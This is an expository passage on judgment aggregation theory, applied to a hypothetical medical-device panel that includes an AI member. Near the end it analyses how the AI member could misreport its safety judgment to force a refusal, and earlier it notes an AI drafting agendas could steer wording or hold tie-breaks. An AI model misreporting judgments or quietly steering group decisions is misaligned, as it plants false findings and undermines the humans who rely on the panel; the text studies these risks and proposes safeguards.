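In List's version of this case, one third of a legislature wants a national park for scientific reasons, one third for religious reasons and one third for economic reasons. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify the park. Under the premise-based procedure, each reason fails by two to one, so the legislature rejects the park even though every legislator supports it.

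The employees who considered giving up a pay rise had the reverse problem. Their votes on the premises committed them to a sacrifice that all of them opposed. Klaus Nehring has examined when a group may override a unanimous view in this way, and the textbook *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) reports two parts of the answer. If the premises are evidentially independent, the members' judgments on them contain all the relevant information, and unanimity on the outcome adds nothing. The answer also depends on what the members have at stake. Judges share responsibility for a verdict, so a court may reasonably follow its findings on the premises. Where the members share an interest in the outcome, as the employees did, their unanimous view should prevail. A medical device panel resembles the court because its members decide on behalf of patients. But if the AI member helps to overrule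 every human, the panel also raises a question of human authority.

A panel's mandate often narrows the choice. A panel that must account for its decisions under a statute needs findings on the statutory tests, but a company board deciding whether to buy a subsidiary may not need findings on its reasons. Adapting a criterion from John Rawls, List suggests that panels vote only on reasons that people with different worldviews could all accept.

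Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the conclusion-based procedure hides each voter's reasoning, a practical concern that applies particularly to AI members. A professor who is supposed to judge a colleague's teaching and research might ignore the teaching, and nobody could tell from the ballot. An AI member could likewise vote against a device because of a feature of the application unrelated to effectiveness or safety. Separate votes on the premises give others two specific answers to compare with the evidence, although they don't reveal how the system reached those answers.

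People without a stake in the theory are divided too. Psychologists showed volunteers sets of judgments that lead to opposite results under the two procedures and asked which procedure they would use. The volunteers tended to favour a single vote on the compound question, partly because they found it simpler. In one experiment, between 35% and 52% preferred separate votes, depending on the condition. In later experiments, each volunteer saw the judgments framed both positively and negatively, and changing the frame was enough to reverse preferences between the procedures. This is a good reason for a panel to choose its procedure before it knows which result each would produce.

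### Which procedure is more often right

If there is a fact about whether the device is effective and safe, one can ask how often each procedure leads to the correct decision. The usual starting point is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates to 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters judge a single proposition, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

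Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, apply the theorem to decisions with several premises. Their shorter paper gives the formulas for two premises that must both hold. Take three members, each right on each premise with probability 0.7, with all errors independent. The formulas give these chances of a correct decision:

| The device is in fact | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
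|---|---|---|
| effective and safe | 61% | 49% |
| only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
| neither | 95% | 98% |

A majority of the three members is right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Under the premise-based procedure, a good device passes only if the majority is right about both premises, which has probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes for a good device only if they judge both premises correctly, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. A majority does so with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.49.

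Now suppose that the device is safe but ineffective. The premise-based procedure wrongly approves it if the majority is right about safety and wrong about effectiveness, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.17. A single member makes these same two judgments with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A vote on the outcome wrongly approves the device if at least two of the three members do so, which has probability 0.11. If the device is neither safe nor effective, the premise-based procedure approves it only if the majority is wrong about both premises, which has probability 0.216² ≈ 0.05. A single member is wrong about both with probability 0.09, and at least two members are with probability 0.02.

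So the conclusion-based procedure is better at keeping bad devices from being approved, while the premise-based procedure gives good devices a better chance of approval. A regulator who mainly fears approving a dangerous product has a reason to prefer a vote on the conclusion, whereas a patient group worried about losing useful treatments has a reason to prefer votes on the premises. List points out that these reasons are reversed when a single premise is enough for the conclusion.

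Overall accuracy depends on how many good devices come before the panel. Suppose each premise is true of a given device with probability *q*, independently of the other. For three members who are right 70% of the time, the two procedures are equally accurate when *q* is about 0.51. If *q* is 0.8, the premise-based procedure leads to the right decision 70% of the time and the conclusion-based one 63%. If *q* is 0.2, the figures are 90% and 93%. Similarly, Bovens and Rabinowicz find more generally that the premise-based procedure is more accurate in most of the cases they consider, but the conclusion-based one can do better with few voters, low competence or premises that are seldom true.

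List objects to this way of scoring because a useless procedure can get a high overall score. If *q* is 0.2, only 4% of devices are both effective and safe, so a panel that rejected every device without reading the files would be right 96% of the time and score higher than both procedures. List therefore keeps the chance of accepting a true conclusion separate from the chance of rejecting a false one, as the table does.

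#### Right for the right reasons

Some of the correct decisions in the table rest on mistakes. Suppose again that the device is safe but ineffective. The panel might correctly refuse it after wrongly finding it both effective and dangerous, or after correctly finding it ineffective but wrongly finding it dangerous. Bovens and Rabinowicz say that a decision is right *for the right reasons* only when it doesn't rest on any such mistake. Under the premise-based procedure, the majority on each premise must be right. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a majority of members must each be right about both premises.

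By this standard, the premise-based procedure is always at least as good as the conclusion-based one. If more than half the members are right about both premises, then more than half are right about each. The reverse isn't always true, because the majorities that are right about effectiveness and about safety may consist of different members. In the three-member example, the premise-based procedure meets the standard 61% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 49%, whatever the device is really like. When the device has exactly one of the two qualities, the conclusion-based procedure correctly refuses it 89% of the time, but 40 of those 89 percentage points come from cases where no majority has the correct reasons.

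If a panel's findings will guide later cases, the panel should give this standard a lot of weight, since a false finding of danger could count against the next device with the same safety design. If only the present decision matters, it may be enough to consider the overall chance of being right. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that the standard does not settle which procedure yields more collective knowledge. On one philosophical account, knowledge is true belief from a reliable method, and the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes more reliable.

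#### Larger panels and better members

Adding members can make the conclusion-based procedure worse. Suppose each member is right 70% of the time on each premise. With five members, a good device passes with probability 70% under the premise-based procedure but only 48% under the conclusion-based one. With 101 members, it passes with probability almost 100% under the premise-based procedure and about 42% under the conclusion-based one. Each member is right on both premises, and so recognizes a good device, only 49% of the time. Because this is below one half, a majority becomes less likely to recognize a good device as the panel grows. Accuracy on each premise must exceed the square root of one half, about 71%, for a larger panel to do better. If the members were right 75% of the time on each premise, each would recognize a good device 56% of the time, and a large panel would do well under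 either procedure.

Suppose instead that the panel of three consists of two people who are right 70% of the time and an AI member that is right 90% of the time. A good device then has a 75% chance of passing if the panel votes on the premises and a 64% chance if it votes on the conclusion. A device with only one of the two qualities has an 89% chance of being refused by votes on the premises and a 93% chance by a vote on the conclusion. The more accurate AI member improves both procedures, but voting on the premises is still better at passing good devices, and voting on the conclusion is still better at refusing devices that lack one quality. These calculations assume independent errors, which is doubtful if the humans read the AI member's analysis before they vote.

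#### When the outcome is easier to judge than the reasons

The calculations so far also assume that members are good at judging the premises. List describes cases in which they are better at judging the conclusion. In one, the board of a space agency must decide whether a shuttle is free of serious risk, which it is if and only if all its components work. An expert may be likely to sense that something is wrong but unlikely to identify the faulty component.

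For example, suppose one of the shuttle's three components is faulty. Each of three experts has a 60% chance of detecting a problem, and an expert who detects one is equally likely to blame any of the three components. If the experts vote on whether the shuttle is safe, they stop it 65% of the time. If they vote on each component, they stop it only when at least two of them blame the same one, which happens 31% of the time. With 101 experts, voting on whether the shuttle is safe would stop it 98% of the time, while voting on each component would almost never stop it.

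List advises voting on the propositions that members can judge better than chance. A panel can measure which propositions an AI member judges that well. A system that has learned to predict device failures from thousands of past records may be accurate about whether a device will fail but poor at explaining why. Its vote would then be more useful on the conclusion, whatever the advantages of public reasons.

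### Who chooses the premises

Under the premise-based procedure, someone must decide which propositions are premises, and Grossi and Pigozzi call it an open question how to do this in a principled way. The decision can determine the outcome even when the ballots stay the same. For example, the chair of the device panel could put only two of the three questions to the vote and let the connection rule supply the third answer.

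| Questions put to the vote | Majority's answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is it effective? Is it safe? | yes, yes | approve |
| Is it effective? Approve it? | yes, no | the device is unsafe |
| Is it safe? Approve it? | yes, no | the device is ineffective |

All three records are consistent, and the chair can choose among them without changing anyone's vote. In the second case, the manufacturer would receive a finding that the device is dangerous, although three of the five members believe it is safe. The last two pairs of questions are generally poor premises, since a panel that found a device ineffective and refused it would leave its safety undecided, but with these ballots nobody would notice the gap. List likewise points out that whoever sets the order of questions has power over the result when a procedure takes them one at a time and lets earlier answers bind later ones.

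Rewording a premise can have the same effect. Grossi and Pigozzi give a three-member example that can be applied to a smaller device panel. One member thinks the device is effective and safe, another thinks it is only effective, and the third thinks it is only safe. Votes on effectiveness and safety lead to approval. If the safety question is replaced with "Does the device either pass both tests or fail both?", the answers to the two questions still settle whether to approve. But two members now answer "no", because each thinks the device passes exactly one test, so the panel refuses it. This rewording would not work on the panel of five, because H4 thinks the device fails both tests and would answer "yes".

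A drafter can also divide a question into parts. Suppose the device counts as effective if it relieves pain or restores movement. H1 and H3 think it only relieves pain, H2 thinks it only restores movement, and H4 and the AI member think it does neither. If the panel votes on effectiveness, the device passes by three votes to two. If it votes on the two benefits separately, pain relief fails by three to two and movement by four to one, so the panel finds the device ineffective and refuses it. Bovens and Rabinowicz construct a similar case, in which voting at a different level of detail reverses the result, and leave open how serious a problem this is for the premise-based procedure.

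Dividing safety into separate hazards has the opposite effect. If three of five members each fear a different hazard and the other two fear none, a panel that votes on safety as a whole finds the device unsafe by three votes to two. If it votes on each hazard separately, it dismisses each one by four to one. Someone who wants an approval therefore benefits from separate votes on hazards, while someone who wants a refusal benefits from separate votes on benefits, and either can defend the request as thoroughness.

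According to Grossi and Pigozzi, who draw on work by Franz Dietrich, such manipulation is possible in general unless the rule satisfies a stronger form of independence, one that covers the propositions on the agenda and every other proposition that the answers to them settle. The premise-based procedure does not meet this condition. A single vote on the conclusion gives the drafter no premises to rearrange, although the wording of the conclusion still matters.

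An AI system that prepares the papers for a meeting can influence the result without having a vote. As part of routine drafting, it may decide whether the panel answers one question about safety or six. A system with data on the members' past decisions could predict which wording would lead to which result, and it might systematically favour one wording even if nobody intended it to. If the system is also a panel member, it has more influence than its one vote in five suggests.

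A panel can reduce this risk by fixing the premises before it sees the application, preferably in the words of its statute or guidelines, and by requiring a human decision for any change to them. It can also ask members to answer at more than one level of detail and compute the verdict at each. If the verdicts differ, the members should know this before they decide.

#### Premises that constrain one another

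Choosing the premises well does not help if they are closely connected. Suppose a board must decide whether to award a contract to bidder *x* and treats pairwise comparisons of bidders *x*, *y* and *z* as its premises. Majority votes on these comparisons can contradict one another before the board draws any conclusion from them. Nehring and Puppe's theorem implies that any rule that always yields a ranking and satisfies independence, monotonicity and unanimity preservation on these comparisons lets one member dictate the ranking.

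Dietrich and Philippe Mongin gave the general result in 2010. They require independence only for the premises but unanimity preservation for the whole agenda. They do not assume that the premises are logically independent of one another or that they settle every conclusion. Grossi and Pigozzi report that Dietrich and Mongin found the exact conditions under which every such rule makes one member a dictator, either over the premises or over the whole agenda. The conditions concern how the premises are connected to one another and to the conclusions. A panel should therefore test for minimal inconsistent sets a second time, on the premises alone, before it decides the premises by majority vote.

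### When new evidence arrives

Panels often learn something after voting. Suppose a new trial shows the device to be unsafe. The panel could ask every member to reconsider and vote again, or it could keep the old votes and revise its collective judgment directly. Dietrich and List (2022), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call a rule *dynamically rational*, relative to a given method of revising judgments, if both procedures always give the same result.

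Majority voting can fail this test even when the majority's judgments are consistent at every stage. In an example based on theirs, three members judge whether a component overheats, whether the manufacturer should recall the device if the component overheats, and whether the manufacturer should recall the device.

| Member | Overheats? | Recall if it overheats? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
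| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| **Majority** | **no** | **no** | **no** |

Member 1 wants a recall for some other reason. A laboratory then establishes that the component does overheat. All three members accept this and otherwise change their views as little as they can. Member 2, who believes that overheating calls for a recall, now supports one. Member 1 still does, so a new vote favours a recall by two to one. But if the panel corrects its own record instead of voting again, there is no recall. It accepts that the component overheats and keeps its other judgments, since it had rejected the claim that overheating calls for a recall.

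Dietrich and List prove that this problem is widespread. They consider methods of revision under which people accept what they learn, change nothing if they already believed it, and keep their judgments consistent and complete. When the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, a rule cannot be dynamically rational relative to such a method if it satisfies universal domain, monotonicity and systematicity and is neither constant nor an oligarchy without default answers. The theorem does not require the panel's judgments to be consistent, so replacing majority voting with a two-thirds threshold for every proposition would not help.

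Premise-based rules can pass the test. Both the members and the panel must revise their judgments on the premises first and then derive everything else from them, and learning the same fact a second time must change nothing. The rule for each premise must also respect unanimity. On the original device panel, suppose again that a trial shows that the device is unsafe. If the members revise first, all five reject safety, while effectiveness still passes by three votes to two, so the panel refuses the device. If the panel instead revises its own findings of "effective" and "safe", it also finds the device effective but unsafe and refuses it. Dietrich and List show that, under some further conditions, only premise-based rules have this property.

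A drawback of this result is that the panel may be unable to take account of information about the conclusion alone, because revision starts from the premises. Suppose it learns from an authority it fully trusts that it should not approve the device, but not whether the device is unsafe or ineffective. Its findings on both premises stay the same, so the connection rule still requires it to approve the device. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this drawback is.

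The theorem also assumes that all members use the same method of revision. On a mixed panel, the AI member might change its judgment on safety after reading a trial report that doesn't convince the humans. The two routes can then give different results, and the panel has to vote again to find out its new collective judgment.

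## Quotas, distance rules and other ways to restore consistency

The premise-based procedure works only if someone has sorted the questions into premises and conclusions. Several other rules don't need this sorting and apply to any agenda. A panel can require larger majorities, choose the consistent verdict closest to the ballots, or settle its questions one at a time. It can also keep majority voting and rely on its members to disagree in a pattern that keeps the majority's answers consistent.

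### Requiring larger majorities

Under a *quota rule*, the panel accepts a proposition when at least *m* of its *n* members accept it. If a "no" needs *m* votes as well, some questions may stay open. Let *z* be the number of propositions in the agenda's largest minimal inconsistent set. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, proved that a rule with the same quota for every proposition never produces a contradiction if

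*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*,

but can produce one if the quota is any lower. For the device panel, *n* is 5 and *z* is 3, so *m* must exceed 3.33 and the quota is four votes. A simple count shows why this is enough. Each consistent member accepts at most two of the propositions *a*, *b* and ¬*c*, so five members give them at most ten votes in total. Accepting all three with four votes each would take twelve.

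On the original ballots, *a*, *b* and ¬*c* have three votes each, so the panel decides nothing. If the law forbids the sale of unapproved devices, this has the same effect as a refusal, but the manufacturer has no finding to contest. A different ballot from the AI member could at most have supplied the fourth vote for effectiveness.

If the panel also votes on its connection rule, the largest minimal inconsistent set grows to four propositions: *a*, *b*, ¬*c* and the rule itself. The formula then gives these quotas:

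| Members | Quota if *z* = 2 | Quota if *z* = 3 | Quota if *z* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The main drawback of the four-vote rule is that the panel may reach no decision. If the five members pick permitted judgment sets at random, the panel approves the device in 16 of the 1,024 profiles, refuses it in 648 and reaches no decision in 360, or about 35%.

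A high quota can also stop a panel from drawing an obvious conclusion. Suppose the quota is four, three members answer yes-yes-yes, one answers yes-no-no and the AI member answers no-yes-no. Effectiveness and safety get four votes each, but approval gets only three, so the panel finds the device effective and safe but has no position on whether to approve it. Dietrich and List show that a uniform quota rules out such gaps only if it requires unanimity or if *z* is at most 2. The panel could add to its record whatever follows from its findings. The record would stay consistent, but the rule would no longer satisfy independence.

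Quotas can also differ from one proposition to another. On the device agenda, only the unanimity rule's quotas always give a complete and consistent verdict. In an example from Dietrich and List, a government votes on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if it has them. The only quotas that guarantee a complete and consistent verdict here require every minister to accept that the weapons exist, but let a single minister commit the government to action. Dietrich and List call this rule questionable. If the third question asks whether action is right if *and only if* the country has the weapons, no quotas guarantee such a verdict.

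### Choosing the closest consistent verdict

A *distance-based rule* considers only the judgment sets that the connection rule permits and adopts the one that disagrees least with the ballots. The best-known version, which Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, call the Kemeny rule, works like this:

1. List the permitted judgment sets.
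2. For each one, count the answers on which it differs from each member's ballot, and add up the counts.
3. Adopt the set with the lowest total.
4. If several sets share the lowest total, apply a tie-break.

The device ballots give the following totals.

| Possible verdict | Disagreements on *a* | On *b* | On *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| effective, safe, approve | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| effective, unsafe, refuse | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
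| ineffective, safe, refuse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| ineffective, unsafe, refuse | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The rule excludes the last verdict and leaves a three-way tie. Whenever majority voting contradicts itself on the device agenda, the distance rule reverses whichever of *a*, *b* and ¬*c* has the fewest supporters. In a five-member panel, each of the three has at least three votes and together they have at most ten, so at least two have exactly three and tie for the fewest. The panel therefore ties in all 150 profiles in which majority voting contradicts itself. A seven-member panel ties in 2,310 of its 2,940 such profiles.

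In the other profiles, the distance rule returns the majority's verdict. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, call this property majority preservation and show that it holds for the Kemeny rule on every agenda. So on the device panel, the distance rule is equivalent to majority voting with the tie-break deciding every contradictory case.

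#### Who should break the tie

Whoever breaks the tie in the device case chooses between an approval and two refusals on opposite grounds. H1, H2, H3 and the AI member each submitted one of the three tied judgment sets, so any of them could use the tie-break to make their own ballot the panel's verdict. If the AI member held the tie-break, it would have one vote in easy cases and decide the contested ones. That would give it much more power than a seat on the panel does, and nobody should grant that power by accident, for example by letting the software that counts the ballots return the first result on its list.

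A written rule adopted before the panel sees the application is a better choice, but it has to be specific. "Refuse in case of doubt" still leaves the panel to choose between refusing the device as dangerous and refusing it as useless. "Keep the majority's findings on the premises" settles the case in favour of approval. If the rule leaves a choice open, a human member named in advance could decide and record the reasons.

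#### How to measure disagreement

The totals in the table depend on how disagreements are counted. H1 and H3 disagree about safety, and therefore also about approval. The usual measure, the *Hamming distance*, treats this as two disagreements. Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object that this counts the same dispute twice. They instead count the fewest steps needed to get from one judgment set to the other, where each step must end at a permitted set and may not skip over a permitted set that lies between its start and end. By this measure, H1 and H3 are one step apart.

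By this measure, approval scores 4, the two refusals on a single ground score 5 each, and refusal on both grounds scores 6, so the panel approves the device without a tie-break. On this agenda, however, the new measure only counts disagreements about the two premises, so it always gives the same result as the premise-based procedure. The seemingly technical choice of a distance measure can therefore determine whether the panel is in effect voting on the reasons.

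Duddy and Piggins illustrate the effect with seven members, of whom two answer yes-yes-yes, two yes-no-no and three no-yes-no. Under the Hamming count, the total distance is 8 for refusing the device as ineffective and 10 for approving it, so the panel refuses it. Under their own measure the totals are 6 and 5, which changes the verdict to approval.

Their measure also has a drawback. On some agendas, it places every permitted judgment set one step from every other, so the rule adopts the most common ballot. Lang and colleagues give a case with eleven voters and six questions in which the majority's answers are consistent, yet the rule reverses three of those answers because three voters submitted identical ballots.

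#### Overruling everyone

Lang and colleagues report that the Kemeny rule and several related distance rules can reject a proposition that every member accepts. For example, three reviewers may all believe that a manufacturer followed the testing rules, which required four trials, each at one of three hospitals. For each trial, however, the three name three different hospitals. The panel votes on thirteen questions, one on whether the manufacturer followed the rules and twelve on whether a particular trial took place at a particular hospital.

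A majority answers "no" to each of the twelve questions about hospitals. To keep the unanimous finding that the manufacturer followed the testing rules, the panel must pick a hospital for each trial against two of the three reviewers, which produces 16 disagreements in total. Rejecting the finding and keeping the twelve majority answers produces only 15, so the distance rule declares that the manufacturer broke the testing rules, which no reviewer believes. A panel that adopts a distance rule for a long agenda could add a safeguard that keeps all unanimous judgments. These judgments never contradict one another, because each member is consistent.

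#### Related rules

The Slater rule reverses as few majority decisions as possible and ignores their margins. On the device ballots it produces the same three-way tie, because reversing any one of the three decisions is enough to restore consistency. Ignoring margins can produce odd results. In an example from Endriss, 21 judges agree that a conclusion holds but differ over which of three grounds supports it. One judge relies on the first ground, which requires one fact. Ten rely on the second, which requires two facts, and ten on the third, which requires three. The agenda also contains the conclusion in two wordings. The Slater rule accepts the first ground, although 20 of the 21 judges reject it, because doing so reverses only one decision. The Kemeny rule accepts the second.

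The Young rule leaves out the fewest members needed to make the remaining majority consistent. On the device panel, leaving out any single member works equally well, so the ballots give no reason to single out the AI member, though a panel that blames its newest member for the contradiction may want to. The resulting ties, taken together, are compatible with all four permitted verdicts.

A *representative-voter rule* adopts the whole ballot of one member. Endriss and colleagues describe three versions, which choose the ballot with the smallest average distance from the others, the ballot closest to the majority's answers, or the most common ballot. The first two leave the device panel tied, as before. The third approves the device, because H1 and H2 answered alike. Under all three, at least one member can explain the whole verdict, which helps when the panel has to give reasons, but on a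 mixed panel the only member who can do so may be the AI system.

### Settling the questions in order

A *sequential rule* takes the questions in a fixed order. If the answers so far settle the next question, the panel derives its answer; otherwise it votes. The record always stays consistent, but the verdict can depend on the order. The device panel votes on the first two questions and derives its answer to the third, overruling its own majority on that question whatever the order. Each of the three tied verdicts results from two of the six possible orders.

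Dietrich and List show that the order in which a group settles questions can make its judgment of fact depend on its choice of policy. In a version of their weapons example, two of three ministers deny that the country has the weapons, two accept that action is right if and only if it has them, and two want to act. If the government settles the fact and the principle first, it takes no action. If it settles the action and the principle first, it has to conclude that the weapons exist, even though two of its three members deny it. This is a good reason to settle questions of fact before questions about what to do.

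Sometimes the calendar sets the order, and contracts make earlier decisions too costly to reverse. Dietrich and List prove that the order cannot affect the outcome of sequential majority voting on an odd-sized panel if and only if the agenda has no minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions. Raising the quota to *m* > *n* − *n*/*z* prevents two orders from giving opposite answers, but one may still give an answer where the other gives none. With a quota of four, the panel that gave four votes to each premise and three to approval would approve the device if it voted on the premises first, but would leave approval undecided if it voted on approval first.

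#### Letting the size of the majority set the order

The *ranked-agenda rule* considers propositions in order from the most votes to the fewest, so the chair does not choose the order. It accepts each proposition that is consistent with those already accepted and skips the rest. Lang and colleagues prove that the rule never overturns unanimous judgments, because these come first and are jointly consistent. In the case of the three reviewers, the rule would keep the finding that the manufacturer followed the testing rules.

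On the device agenda with an odd panel, this rule always agrees with the Kemeny rule, ties included, because both give up the least supported of *a*, *b* and ¬*c*. They can differ on richer agendas. One of Lang and colleagues' examples has 17 voters, and it can be read as a vote on these statements about a device:

| Statement | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 13 | 4 |
| It is effective and safe | 6 | 11 |
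| It is effective and cheap | 10 | 7 |
| It is effective and durable | 10 | 7 |
| It has a local supplier | 10 | 7 |

The ranked rule accepts that the device is safe (13 votes) and that it is not both effective and safe (11 votes). Together these imply that the device is ineffective, so the rule rejects the third and fourth statements despite their majorities. The Kemeny rule instead reverses the single majority of 11 to 6, because that adds five disagreements, while reversing two majorities of 10 to 7 adds six. The ranked rule gives priority to the largest majorities, whereas under the Kemeny rule several small majorities can outweigh a larger one. A panel that chooses the Kemeny rule should therefore check for questions that repeat part of another question, as the third and fourth statements do here, because each repetition adds weight.

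Even the ranked rule often needs a tie-break, which can change the verdict. Endriss and colleagues describe eleven technicians looking for the fault in a system with four components. They know that component 1 is faulty, or component 3 is, or both 2 and 4 are. Yet each component has a majority who believe it works, with 8, 7, 7 and 6 votes for components 1 to 4. The rule first accepts that component 1 works. Components 2 and 3 are then tied. If the rule next accepts that component 2 works, the verdict is that only component 3 is faulty, but if it accepts that component 3 works, the verdict is that components 2 and 4 are faulty.

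### The cost of computing a result

Applying a quota rule requires only counting, but applying a distance rule means searching through possible judgment sets, whose number can double with every added question. No known method avoids this search on all agendas. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding the Kemeny rule's result is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems an ordinary algorithm could solve quickly with the help of a device that instantly solves problems in NP, if the number of questions it put to the device grew only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The ranked-agenda rule is even harder by this standard if the task is to determine whether *some* way of breaking ties leads to a given answer. With a fixed tie-break, the panel needs just one consistency check for each proposition it considers.

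These results describe how the computation grows as agendas get longer, and they matter little for a panel with a dozen questions. The device panel has four permitted judgment sets and three questions, so once someone has counted the votes, finding every set's total means adding up only twelve numbers. Twenty questions allow about a million combinations, and an ordinary computer can quickly add up twenty numbers for each. Extra members barely increase the work, because the calculation uses only the vote totals. With fifty closely connected questions there could be a quadrillion sets, and the panel would need specialized software.

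Results can also be easy to compute for long agendas if few combinations of findings are possible. According to De Haan (2019), when the admissible combinations are listed, a computer can check each one and keep the one closest to the members' judgments. A panel that must choose among thirty standard verdicts has only thirty totals to compare, however many findings each verdict contains. Working out how to gain by misreporting can be harder than computing the result, according to *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (2024), but this difficulty does not protect panels with short agendas.

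For most panels, the main drawback of a distance rule is that its result is hard to explain. Anyone can check a count of four votes out of five, but a total distance of 15 against 16 over thirteen questions is harder to defend to a manufacturer. The panel should therefore publish the permitted verdicts with their scores and the tie-break it applied.

### When the members disagree along one line

Majority voting produces consistent judgments on any agenda if the members' judgments meet a condition that Christian List identified, called *unidimensional alignment*. The condition holds if the members can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The dividing point may differ from one proposition to the next.

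On a panel with an odd number of members, the member in the middle of the line is then in the majority on every question, because any group that starts at one end and contains more than half the members must include the middle one. The majority's verdict is therefore the middle member's judgment set, which is consistent.

The four people on the device panel meet this condition in the order H1, H2, H3, H4. The first three accept effectiveness, and the first two accept safety and approval, so they differ only in how strict they are. The AI member, which finds the device safe but ineffective, doesn't fit anywhere in this order. It would have to come right after H1 and H2 because it agrees with them on safety, but H3 has to come right after them because it agrees with them on effectiveness. Any of the AI member's other three possible ballots would have fitted.

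Dietrich and List later found a weaker condition, which Endriss explains. Majority voting is consistent if every minimal inconsistent set of two or more propositions contains two that no member accepts together. On the device agenda, the majority's verdict can be inconsistent only if members cast all three of the ballots yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no. Endriss doubts that such conditions are as natural as *single-peakedness*, the corresponding condition on preferences. Under single-peakedness, people place the options on a common scale and like an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

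#### Whether discussion produces such a line

Members who talk before they vote may come to see the question in the same terms. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List distinguishes agreement on the answer from *meta-level* agreement, which is a shared view of what the dispute is about, for example how much risk is acceptable. Members who agree at the meta-level can still take opposite sides, but their agreement could make it possible to order them along a single scale, such as from least to most willing to accept risk.

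The best evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public answer questions before and after discussing an issue. In *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) found that participants' preferences moved closer to single-peakedness. The shift was larger on issues of low public salience and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the answer did not generally grow, so it does not explain the shift.

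This supports the idea of meta-level agreement among people, but the result doesn't automatically apply to a device panel. The study measured rankings of policy options, not judgments on linked propositions. It also found movement towards a structure, while a panel needs the structure to hold, or nearly hold, in the case before it. On the device panel, a single ballot was enough to break the line.

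An AI member makes the assumption more doubtful. If it reads the file and votes without joining the discussion, the humans' talk gives it no reason to adopt their view of what the dispute is about. If it joins in, it may move towards their view, or they may move towards its own. Either shift could produce a line, but an AI that has learned to judge devices as the humans do contributes less. One reason to seat an AI member is that it may notice what people miss, and an AI that does so is more likely to combine answers in ways no human colleague does, such as "safe but useless".

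A panel can count how often all three critical ballots occurred together in its past votes. A low count would suggest that contradictions will be rare. The panel would still need to agree in advance which of the other rules to apply when a contradiction occurs.

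## When an AI member gains by misreporting its judgment

When the device panel uses the premise-based procedure, the AI member's sincere "yes" on safety helps to approve a device that the AI member considers ineffective. If it votes "no" on safety despite believing the device is safe, safety fails by three votes to two and the panel refuses the device, which is the outcome the AI member favours.

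H3, who thinks the device is effective but dangerous, can also turn the approval into a refusal by falsely answering "no" on effectiveness. A fifth human with the AI member's views would have the same opportunity, so the weakness lies in the procedure.

The AI member's false "no" vote also leaves a false finding in the record, which describes the device as effective but dangerous, although three of the five members think it is safe.

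### Opportunity and incentive

Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to gain by misreporting from the incentive to do so. A rule is *manipulable* if, in at least one profile, a member who disagrees with the panel about a proposition could change the panel's judgment on it to match the member's own by submitting a different judgment set. Manipulability depends only on the ballots and the results. The premise-based procedure is manipulable because the AI member can make the panel reject *c*.

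Whether a member would use the opportunity depends on what it wants, which its judgments don't determine. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. The owner may want the group to reject this claim if accepting it will raise taxes on emissions. A rule is *strategy-proof* for a given kind of motivation if no member with that motivation ever gains by misreporting.

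Their main results assume that members want the panel to agree with them. If one verdict agrees with a member on every proposition where a second verdict does, and perhaps on others, the member must like the first at least as much as the second. If nothing else is known about the members' preferences, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is non-manipulable. The owner of the oil company doesn't fit the assumption, and an AI member might not either.

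### Rules that leave no opportunity

Dietrich and List prove that a rule with universal domain is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. To see why these two properties are sufficient, suppose a member disagrees with the panel about safety. By independence, the member can affect that finding only through its answer on safety. By monotonicity, changing that answer cannot overturn the finding, because the change adds support to the side the member opposes.

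For the other direction, suppose that a rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which the same members accept safety, but the panel's findings on safety differ. If we turn the first profile into the second by replacing one ballot at a time, the panel's finding changes at some step, although the member whose ballot changed gave the same answer on safety both times. The panel therefore disagrees with that member under one of the two ballots, and the member can remove the disagreement by submitting the other. If a rule is independent but not monotonic, some member can defeat a proposition by voting for it, so a member who rejects the proposition can gain by pretending to accept it.

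Majority voting on every proposition passes this test, although it can produce contradictory judgments. The conclusion-based procedure also passes, as does a quota of four votes for every proposition, but both leave some propositions undecided. The premise-based procedure fails because the votes on safety affect the judgment on approval. It is still non-manipulable on the premises, since the panel decides each by majority vote.

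Filling the gaps that a quota leaves can again let the AI member gain by misreporting its judgment. In the earlier case, effectiveness and safety each just reach the quota of four votes, but approval does not. The AI member votes "no" on effectiveness, "yes" on safety and "no" on approval. If the panel then adds whatever follows from its findings, it approves the device. The AI member could prevent this by voting "no" on safety, because safety would then have only three votes and the panel could no longer derive approval.

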